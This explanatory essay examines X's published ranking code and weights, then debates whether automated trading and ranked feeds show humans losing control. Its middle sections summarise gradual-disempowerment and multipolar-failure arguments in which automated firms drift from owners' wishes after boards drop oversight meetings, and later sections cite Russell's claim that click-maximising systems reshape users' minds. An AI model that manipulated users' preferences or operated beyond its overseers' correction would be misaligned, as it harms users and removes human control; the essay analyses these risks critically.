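Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the code a standard engagement predictor. He thought the most important disclosure was the list of weights, which no major platform had published before. Twitter released the weights separately because staff changed them too often to keep them in the code.

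A reply that the author answered had a weight of 75. Sources disagree about the weight of an ordinary reply. ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5, or 27 times the weight of a like, while Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that a reply was worth 27 retweets. Twitter revised the weights soon after publishing them, which may explain the difference. Musk had promised to keep the code up to date, but X never did, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

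On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new algorithm within seven days, including the part that selects advertisements, and to update it every four weeks. X's engineers released it on 20 January, without the advertising code. They wrote in the documentation, *x-algorithm*, published by Musk's company xAI, that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model adapted from Grok, xAI's language model, now did most of the ranking.

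According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers had defined hundreds of features, or inputs to the model, for the 2023 system, such as whether a post had a picture and how many followers its author had. The new model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads the sequence of a user's past likes, replies and other actions, and learns for itself which patterns predict the next action.

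X removed hand-made inputs, but people there still decide which reactions the model predicts, how much each one counts, which posts to filter out and how to adjust the scores afterwards. The January code had a place for the weights, but X withheld the numbers "for security reasons". X also withheld the trained model and its training data.

### Why researchers learned less from it

Researchers found the January release less informative than the 2023 one, partly because the weights were missing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called both versions "redacted" and told Engadget that neither allowed outsiders to audit the feed. Narayanan had made a similar point about the first release. Twitter could not publish its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so nobody outside the company could find out why it had recommended a particular post.

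The new design also made the ranking harder to interpret. Thickstun said that decisions were moving into neural networks, out of the public's view and beyond the understanding of X's own engineers. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argued that earlier code had openly revealed preferences, such as one for Musk's posts, whereas a bias in the new system could be hidden in what the model had learned. His claim about the earlier code may be too strong, since helloai describes the reference to Musk in the 2023 code as a label used in telemetry, the data a company collects to monitor its own system. His point about the new system holds whatever that label did. Finding a preference spread across a model's learned numbers requires running tests on the model, whereas a reader can find an explicit rule by searching the code.

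According to Narayanan, the 2023 formula already multiplied predicted probabilities by weights. This contradicts Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, who told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and replies, and that the new one used Grok's predictions. Lazzaroni also objected that X had published the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs, which was true in January.

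X's next major update came on 15 May, after almost four months instead of four weeks. It raised the number of predicted reactions from 15 to 19 and included a small version of the model that outsiders could run, but still no weights.

### The August weights

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights, many of its filters and the code it uses to train the model, which answered one of the main complaints from January. The release made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table gives the main values from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and from JOPR, which adds the figure for viewing time.

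| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Each second spent viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply probabilities, not counts. X's developers explained this in a correction they added the day after some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report gets 0.05, 0.05 and −0.023 from these, for a total of about 0.077. If the chance of a report rises to 0.1%, the total falls to −0.134, and the post drops below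 every post with a positive score.

Viewing time now counts as well. Thirty seconds of expected viewing adds 0.12, more than the like and the reply in this example combined. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a term, because people often stop to look at trashy posts they would never share.

The August code also contains many rules that people set by hand. The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with later posts falling toward a minimum of 25%. The system can move one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around 15th or 16th place. If two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. Another rule removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian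 election law. X's engineers had claimed only that they removed "most" heuristics, and those that remain have a large effect on what people see.

X has still not published the full trained model it runs or the auction that selects advertisements. According to *What's missing* (2026), X also blanked out several of the thresholds that trigger its safety rules and left out the instructions for Grox, the system that classifies new posts. Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code and weights match what X is running on a given day.

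X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited the reach of their posts. In September it added notices about posts whose visibility X had reduced because of local laws (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). The tool can show users that a label applied, but not why the model expected few people to reply.

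Even with every weight published, it is hard to predict how a change would affect what people see. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers. A higher score changes which posts people see, and their reactions change later predictions, so the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. X can measure the effect by giving two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the feed, but outsiders who have only the code cannot.

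## The view that control passes to the process when automation succeeds

Trading programs and ranked feeds mostly did what their operators wanted. Some writers think this kind of success is how people lose control, through a series of sensible decisions that nobody would call a mistake. No single writer sets out the whole argument, but its strongest version has five premises:

1. Automating a decision gives a firm an advantage.
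2. Its rivals must then automate too, or lose business.
3. The automated decisions become too fast, too numerous or too opaque for people to oversee.
4. People's skills and institutions adapt to the automated system.
5. Going back becomes costly for anyone who does it alone.

According to this argument, if all five hold, control of the overall outcome passes from people to the process, even though every part of the process works. Several writers who defend this view worry mainly about future AI and mention markets and social media as early or partial examples.

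### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible but more important reason, in their view, is that these systems have always needed people to run them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, so people do most of the work and also decide what most of it is for.

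If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends, and so does the protection it gave. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a civilisation can drift away from what people want while each AI system correctly follows its instructions, without any system rebelling or deceiving anyone. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Losses in one area also spread to others, for example when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence law and public opinion.

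Kulveit and colleagues say little about trading or feeds. They list trading algorithms, along with product recommendation and logistics, among the systems to which people have delegated "some small amount of choices", and add that individual people still guide most economic activity. Markets too fast for people to take part in appear only in their most extreme future scenario. Their claims about feeds are stronger. They write, without offering evidence, that recommendation algorithms and experiments that compare versions of a product on different users have already made content more addictive. They add that creators already cater to the algorithms' quirks. They also note that society has slowly become more aware of the dangers of social media algorithms, which suggests that people can still learn to resist a system after it has spread.

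*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses trading more directly, in an imagined scenario. A financial firm deploys AI systems that outcompete human traders. The firm sees this as a success, and its competitors copy it. Much later, company boards that try to overrule their AI systems see their share prices fall, because the systems had the better strategy. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, but this one explains why nobody would object early on, when the firms giving up control are also the ones making money.

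### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to explain why stopping one firm or system might not help. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out the same way whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out its steps.

Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. The people at the front choose the route and those behind follow. They can change places without changing where the group ends up, so the process is also agent-agnostic. He points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one person away.

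He then tells a story in which companies adopt software to manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, in what he calls a production web, and sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that consumers are being harmed. Their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. In the end, production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

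Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure keeps removing slower producers, whoever they are. He compares this pressure to a control loop. It works somewhat like a thermostat whose setting nobody chose.

Critch wrote the stories to end alike, so they illustrate what robustness would mean but don't show that any real market has it. He notes that a disaster can be both an accident and the result of such a process, so better engineering and weaker competitive pressure can both make it less likely. He also says that some of these processes do good, and cites research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

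### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied that the outcome in the story comes from an ordinary malfunction in the companies' software. He saw no reason why a company whose software served its shareholders would end up producing for the sake of production. Such a company would still automate, trade and invest as efficiently as it could, but it would then spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, its software would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Critch had written that the companies' true objectives were opaque networks of numbers left over from training, which Christiano took to mean that the software was misaligned.

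Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating "very close to perfect" as perfect is dangerous. The number 0.9999 is nearly 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. He described a company whose board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to continue without meeting. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every company's board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they never reach an agreement. Critch cited antitrust law as one obstacle.

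Christiano thought this still described misalignment. Software that satisfies its owners from day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

He also argued that preserving human values costs little. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one investor reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on things people care about. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss could be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the investor's share is multiplied by

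10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

which is a loss of less than a third over an enormous period of growth. Christiano added that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch agreed that the long-run loss is tiny, but thought the danger comes early. Suppose a faction within one society cares only about output and makes that society slightly more productive. The easiest way for a rival society to keep up is to copy the faction's methods, which spreads them further. Each step is too small to make leaders meet and agree on limits.

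Christiano asked why the faction would be better at gaining influence. He also asked why industries focused on output in competing countries would cooperate, since a firm that gives its methods to foreign rivals does worse than one that sells them. Critch replied that automated firms would be better at making deals, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He held to his main claim that each part of the web could serve its owners well enough for them to keep it running while the web as a whole worked against them. The two did not settle the point.

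Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a few governments have the power to force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He said they would act if their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI safety this century.

Christiano's argument is strongest for people who own the firms, because a platform could serve its shareholders perfectly and still leave its readers worse informed. When Critch mentioned workers who feel used by their employers, Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, which is a different problem from firms failing their shareholders. But in trading and social media, the people who may have lost control are mostly supervisors, investors and users, few of whom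 own the systems.

His estimate also assumes that a small handicap causes only a small loss. That is reasonable when returns are proportional to the amount invested, but an order book rewards whoever arrives first. A market maker that reacts slightly later than its rivals can miss most of the good trades and be left with the bad ones, so even a little caution could be expensive. Platforms are more like Christiano's investor. Facebook's 2018 change reduced the time people spent there, yet an internal note the following year still listed revenue among its gains.

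Critch doesn't estimate how much business a board would lose by continuing to hold meetings, so it is unclear whether boards are unable or unwilling to do so. And since his remedy is an agreement among the boards, anyone who could arrange or impose one would still control the outcome.

### When people's goals change to suit the system

In Critch's story, people's goals stay the same but are no longer met. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes how the goals themselves might change. He uses the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means."

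One of his examples is standardised testing in American schools. Computers could score multiple-choice answers, so college entrance tests used multiple-choice questions. Many students spent much of their last year of school practising for these tests. Officials began to worry that basic writing skills were declining, because schools had little reason to teach what the tests did not measure. The tests worked as designed and nobody misused them, but in practice the goal of education had shifted toward what a machine could mark.

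Winner compares technology to a car that still has someone at the wheel, so he does not claim that it runs itself. But he thinks the relationship between car and driver has become problematic. He comes close to Critch's idea in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*. There he considers it more important to ask what governs a technological society, and whether conditions would be the same whoever held power, than to ask who governs it.

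Facebook's "meaningful interactions" metric fits this account well, since the company turned its aim of more valuable contact with friends and family into a points formula. But the formula did not fully replace that aim. Staff kept surveying users and later cut the weight on angry reactions, so they could still distinguish what the formula measured from what they had wanted from it.

Trading firms fit the idea of reverse adaptation less well. They pay for speed because it earns them money, which was their goal from the start. A clearer example would be a regulator that came to judge a market by its spreads, because they are easy to measure, and lost interest in whether the market helped companies raise capital.

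Winner also describes organisations that try to control the sources of their own goals. They dominate the markets they sell in, influence the agencies that regulate them, or look for a new mission when the old one is finished, as NASA did after the Moon landings. People do the lobbying, so these examples are at least as good evidence of organised power as of technology out of control.

### Markets as machines and people as tools

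*Our Skynet Moment*, a chapter of technology publisher Tim O'Reilly's 2017 book *WTF?*, is named after the AI system that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. O'Reilly argues that the financial market is already such a machine, a hybrid of people and algorithms that its creators no longer fully understand or control. He mentions high-speed trading, in which a person without a computer is at an immense disadvantage.

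O'Reilly's main concern, though, is the market's "fitness function", the quantity it selects for. After the Second World War, he writes, Western governments aimed for full employment, and from the 1970s they aimed for low inflation instead. Companies then made a rising share price their main purpose. He dates this change to a 1981 speech by Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, who said the company would sell or close any business that wasn't both a leader in its market and growing faster than the market as a whole. Executives who put other goals first risk being fired or sued. O'Reilly repeats a story about the head of a very large company who tried to consider social value in its decisions, but reversed course after investors quickly punished the company.

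This supports the premise about competitive pressure, but some of O'Reilly's other evidence counts against it. He cites the retailer REI, a cooperative owned by its customers, and the fund manager Vanguard, owned by its own funds, as companies that prospered without serving outside shareholders. His most striking evidence that nobody understood the market comes from a former bank chief executive, who said that modelling one slice of one mortgage-based security took about three hours on one of the fastest computers in the United States. Those securities helped cause the 2008 crisis, but they have little to do with programs that trade shares. O'Reilly also says that people chose this future themselves and that a system's design determines its outcomes, so much of his argument supports the view that bad design is to blame.

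The information-systems researchers Demetis and Lee make the boldest claim in *When Humans Using the IT Artifact Becomes IT Using the Human Artifact* (2018), where they argue that technology was once a tool people used but now shapes and uses people. They draw on systems theory, which separates a system from its environment. When programs make the decisions and respond to each other's decisions, people move from the system into its environment. People can still disturb the system and feel its effects, but they no longer take part in what it does.

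Their main illustration is the 2010 Flash Crash. In an article for The Conversation, Demetis writes that the programs contained no bug and that share prices fell because millions of automated decisions affected one another. He contrasts this with the crash of 1987, when some brokers stopped answering their phones to avoid sell orders. A person needs about 215 milliseconds to click a button, which is far too slow for today's markets. Demetis concludes that people's only remaining purpose is to reconfigure the algorithms after each failure.

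That conclusion is too strong. People at trading firms still decide what a program should maximise and how much it may hold, and Demetis accepts that the people who create algorithms can influence them on a small scale. Anyone who can reconfigure a system after a failure has some control over what it does next. His statement that algorithms alone conduct 85% of currency trading is weaker evidence than it seems, because algorithms often only carry out trades that people have chosen.

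The Flash Crash is also a single event, which makes it weak support for a claim about technology in general. O'Reilly describes it as trading programs responding to a rogue trader's manipulation, which would make it partly a case of misuse. Christian Borch, who studies how writers use the crash, questions the impact they often attribute to it. He suggests that it attracts so much attention partly because it evokes familiar fears of technology and of herd behaviour.

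### How well the premises fit trading and feeds

The best-supported premise is that automation brings an advantage. Liquidity suppliers kept more of each spread after the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes, and Meta says better recommendations have increased the time people spend on its apps. Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, mostly predicts such gains from future AI, so the two cases provide evidence missing from their arguments.

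Both argue at length that rivals must follow, but they are discussing companies in general. In trading, the premise is convincing for market makers, who compete for the same orders within fractions of a second, but less so for pension funds, most of which still rely on people to choose investments. For feeds, it is largely an assumption. Twitter and Instagram gave up their newest-first feeds in 2016, but this does not show that they would have failed if they had kept them. Kulveit and colleagues mention network effects, which put people at a disadvantage if they stay away from a system that everyone else uses. For a large platform, these effects may weaken the pressure to compete, because people stay where their friends are even if the feed is a little less engaging.

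Defenders of this view are right that nobody can approve each order in a fast market or check every feed on a large platform. But they tend to assume that people who cannot oversee individual decisions also lose control of the result, which does not follow. A trading firm can limit its losses without reviewing each order, and a platform can compare two versions of its feed on randomly chosen users. Judging whether a regulator can do something similar for a whole market, or a public for its culture, requires evidence about that regulator or public.

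Kulveit and colleagues support the premise about skills by arguing that once people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine harder to do without. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. They do not show that it happened in trading, where floor brokers and specialists lost most of their work but firms still need people who can design and test the programs. Institutions did adapt, since exchanges dropped many of the duties they had once imposed on market makers. On social media, creators adapt their posts to the ranking formula, but the platform can change that formula at any time, so their adaptation could reflect the platform's control as much as anyone's loss of it.

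Some participants would clearly be worse off if they went back while others did not. A market maker that waited for a person to approve each change would lose money to faster traders. A creator who ignores the ranking formula may lose readers, and a user who leaves a platform loses touch with friends who stay. Platforms seem freer to act alone, as Facebook's 2018 change suggests.

A change that would ruin a firm acting alone may do little harm if every firm makes it together. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that common rules would hold for long. People have more incentive to evade a rule the more value they give up by following it, and a country that restricts AI by itself may lose ground to countries that do not. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, but they give no example of a rule for trading or social media that failed in this way.

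## The view that these are ordinary design failures

Some economists and computer scientists think the harms of fast trading and ranked feeds come from ordinary design choices people made, such as the rule that an exchange handles messages one at a time or the decision that a feed should maximise clicks. If so, the remedy is to choose differently, and it is misleading to say that a process has taken control. This view is most convincing when its supporters can identify the choice at fault, explain how it does harm and describe a replacement. They have done this in most detail for the race for speed on exchanges.

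### Wrong measures, outside costs and bad rules

A design can fail because pursuing its proxy objective no longer serves its purpose. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, as were the fake accounts at Wells Fargo. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant.

All four could affect a feed that ranks posts by comments in order to promote worthwhile conversation. Comments and good conversation are only loosely related, so the posts with the most comments will usually be less worthwhile than you would expect from their comment counts (regressional). The relationship may also change at the extremes, for example if posts with 20 comments usually have good discussions but those with 2,000 usually have fights (extremal). Close friends comment on each other's posts, but getting strangers to comment does not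 make them friends (causal). Creators can learn to bait people into commenting (adversarial). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further does nothing for the goal it stands for, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. For example, a feed that picks the one post in a million with the most predicted clicks will probably pick a good post if clicks never stray far from a post's real value, but if a few posts attract far more clicks than they are worth, it will probably pick one of those. Majka and El-Mhamdi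 (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the simplifying assumption that these gaps are unrelated to the goal and find that, when extreme values of both are rare, a link between the two does not change the nature of the effect.

A measure that is harmless in a clumsy program can therefore cause harm in a capable one that searches millions of posts. This part of the design view is close to the idea of losing control through success, although its proponents still attribute the harm to the measure.

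Other harms are externalities, which fall on people outside a transaction, as smoke from a factory does. When a measure no longer serves its purpose, the operator also gets a result it doesn't want and has a reason to fix the problem, but an operator that causes an externality may be getting exactly what it wants. A platform could profit from a post that sets neighbours against each other, and part of the harm could fall on someone who has never opened the app. Better measurement would not help in that case unless a tax, a law or the threat of a lawsuit also gave the platform a reason to reduce the harm.

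A market can also have a bad rule, under which participants each act sensibly but together create waste. Outsiders often pay for this waste, so it may look like an externality. A better rule could remove the reason for the wasteful behaviour, whereas a tax would only discourage it.

### Why an order book rewards speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the race for speed to the rule that an order book handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, however close together.

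Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at $20.01 when the share is worth $20.00. News that every trader receives at the same instant then raises the value by 9 cents, to $20.09, so the offer is now 8 cents too cheap. The firm sends a message to cancel it, while four other firms, all equally fast, send orders to buy. The exchange must process one of the five messages first, and each has the same chance. One time in five, the cancellation comes first and the firm loses nothing. Four times in five, a rival buys the share first and the firm loses 8 cents. Its expected loss is

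4/5 × 8 = 6.4 cents a share.

Budish and his co-authors call this sniping, or latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message takes effect. The firm that posted the offer made no mistake, since it saw the news when its rivals did and reacted just as fast. But the more rivals it has, the more likely it is to lose the race. With *N* equally fast firms, it loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is half the time against one rival and nine times in ten against nine.

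The firm has to recover these losses from its other customers. In the model, the spread settles at the level where quoting prices is as profitable as sniping. Suppose that for every such jump in value, up or down, eight ordinary investors each trade one share and pay the firm one cent more than a fair price. The firm collects 8 cents from them and loses 6.4 cents in the race on average, which leaves 1.6 cents. Each of its four rivals wins one race in five and so also earns 8/5 = 1.6 cents on average, which means no firm has a reason to switch roles.

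Together the five firms earn 8 cents, which is what the investors paid. If speed costs each firm 1.6 cents per jump, the firms spend the full 8 cents on cables, computers and engineers. Nobody in this model has private information, and holding shares carries no risk, so without sniping, competition would shrink the spread to zero.

*The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish 2023) describes what firms have paid for speed. In 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. Traders use such links, for example, to trade a futures contract and a fund that track the same index of large American companies. The two prices move together over an hour or a minute, but over a few milliseconds one moves before the other, and the first trader to notice can buy the cheaper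 product and sell the more expensive one. In data from 2005 to 2011, competition on speed did not eliminate these profits.

Ordinary exchange records don't show most of the race between high-frequency traders because they leave out messages that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used records of every message about the shares in London's FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. It found about one race a minute in each of the 100 largest companies' shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

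The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors around 0.42 basis points of the value traded, or about $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. They also estimate that ending the races would make liquidity 17% cheaper. On a $4,590 purchase, the races cost about 19 cents, compared with the roughly eight cents investors saved when the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes. The two figures come from different markets and decades, so one cannot simply subtract them, but they suggest that a better rule could be worth about as much to investors as some of the gains from automation. Budish blames the rule the fast firms trade under, not the firms themselves, and writes that the root problem "isn't 'evil HFTs'" (high-frequency traders).

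### Auctions at fixed intervals

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold an auction at short fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive during each interval, finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers are offering, and executes every trade in that auction at that price. Unfilled orders can wait for the next auction.

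Holding auctions at regular intervals weakens the advantage of speed, because most news arrives early enough in an interval for every firm to react before the auction. Suppose auctions take place every 100 milliseconds and one firm is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another. Its lead matters only if the news arrives during one particular tenth of a millisecond near the end of the interval, which is one thousandth of the time, whereas in a continuous market it would matter every time.

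The auction also makes fast firms compete on price. Suppose the firm in the example fails to cancel its offer to sell at $20.01 before the auction, and the four rivals all know that the share is worth $20.09. Arriving first no longer secures the share, so a rival must outbid the others. They bid the price up to about $20.09, and the firm receives that price instead of $20.01. It therefore loses almost nothing and no longer needs to charge other investors for the risk.

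In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, Budish and his co-authors also argued that the auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely. More shares would be on offer at each price, and exchanges would no longer have to assume that computers are infinitely fast. Budish adds that exchange computers sometimes fall behind in continuous markets, as they did in the 2010 Flash Crash, and that trading programs skip some error checks to save time. This part of the case is more speculative, since a program with a bad strategy could still trade badly in every auction.

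Other rules could also weaken the race for speed. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies markets in which traders bid money for a place at the front of the queue instead of building faster equipment.

### Does the repair work?

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, objects that no trade can happen between periodic auctions, so no new price can form. Traders have to wait for the next auction to act on news, while an order book lets them act at once. Longer intervals let prices go stale, but shorter ones bring back some of the race for speed. In Aldridge's model, traders are worse off overall with batch auctions than on ordinary exchanges, partly because even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. If auctions run every tenth of a second, that wait averages a twentieth of a second, which is trivial for a pension fund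 but could matter to a firm trading the same asset on several markets.

The best real-world test comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange used batch auctions for years and switched to continuous trading in March 2020, the reverse of what Budish and his co-authors recommend. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found, as the theory predicts, that traders who posted offers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, trading became more expensive, and the order book displayed fewer shares.

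Others disagree. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that after the switch to continuous trading, the number of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads fell. Citadel Securities is one of the largest market makers and has an interest in continuous trading, but Aldridge also cites research by Lee and colleagues that found improved liquidity and price accuracy for small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders captured more of these gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. The switch also coincided with the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, so simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable.

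Taiwan's auctions were much less frequent than the proposed ones. By 2014 the exchange had shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5, which is still fifty times the proposed tenth of a second. An earlier study that Aldridge cites found that the market generally worked better at 5 seconds than at 25. The results from Taiwan therefore don't settle whether very short auctions would help. The evidence that the race exists and costs investors money is much stronger than the evidence that such auctions would improve every market.

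### Feeds that misread their users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a platform run only to please its users could serve them badly. Platforms infer what users want from their behaviour, but people sometimes do things they would not choose on reflection. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

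In the model, a user has two ways of deciding. An impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears, while a reflective self thinks ahead about whether the visit is worth the time. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The outcome depends on four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self wants more.
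- *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, a quality the paper calls "moreishness".

The user first views items that the reflective self wants, 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, each worth *v* − *W* after allowing for the time it takes. Then the reflective self is ready to leave, but the impulsive self may keep going for a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These give the user nothing and cost *W* each. So, for a user who visits at all:

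items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Average items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
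| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

The platform can see how much the user views (the middle column) but not the value the user gets (the last column). As viewing doubles from 5 items to 10, the feed appears to be improving, while its value to the user falls to zero. Viewing peaks at that point, and one more step in the same direction makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

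Longer visits can also mean that users are getting more value. If *p* stays at 0 and better content raises *q* to 0.9, the user again views 10 items, but now gets a net value of 10. A platform that measures only how long people stay cannot tell this feed from the one that gives them nothing, even if it tests both on randomly chosen users.

The model assumes that content does not change what users want, and it treats the reflective self's judgement as the user's true preference, which someone who enjoys idle scrolling might dispute. It does not estimate how much of their actual viewing people regret. Real platforms also have more information than the one in the model. Facebook surveyed its users in 2018 and learned that many thought their feeds had become worse, so an innocent misreading of what users wanted cannot fully explain what it did afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately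 left out the profit motive to show that removing it would not be enough.

Their diagnosis points to repairs. A platform can use surveys or other data to learn which content people are glad to have seen, then give that content more weight. It can also change features such as autoplay, which keep people watching without their deciding to. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray discusses a paper on such alternatives, whose authors include LinkedIn and Pinterest staff. He considers engagement useful in several ways, despite its drawbacks. Stray and two co-authors also expect platforms to keep optimising for it, according to *What's Right and What's Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

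### Russell's argument about the wrong objective

In Kleinberg's model, the platform misreads what users want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a feed could also change what they want. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the main passage. Russell says that a program that maximises clicks does better by making people more predictable than by just showing them things they like to click on, because it is easier to find things that a predictable person will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

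Suppose a user with broad interests clicks on three suggestions in ten, but would click on six in ten if they cared mainly about one political cause. A program rewarded for every click over a year gains by moving the user toward that cause, even if it loses some clicks on the way. Nobody has to intend this, and the program needs no concept of politics. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes Russell as saying that the algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to increase its reward.

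The argument depends on the program being rewarded for later clicks. The scoring formulas that X and Facebook used add up predicted reactions to one post at a time, so a post gets no extra points for changing the user's tastes. But a company that compares versions of its feed over several months and keeps the one that brings people back most often could choose a version that changes users' tastes, without knowing why that version did best.

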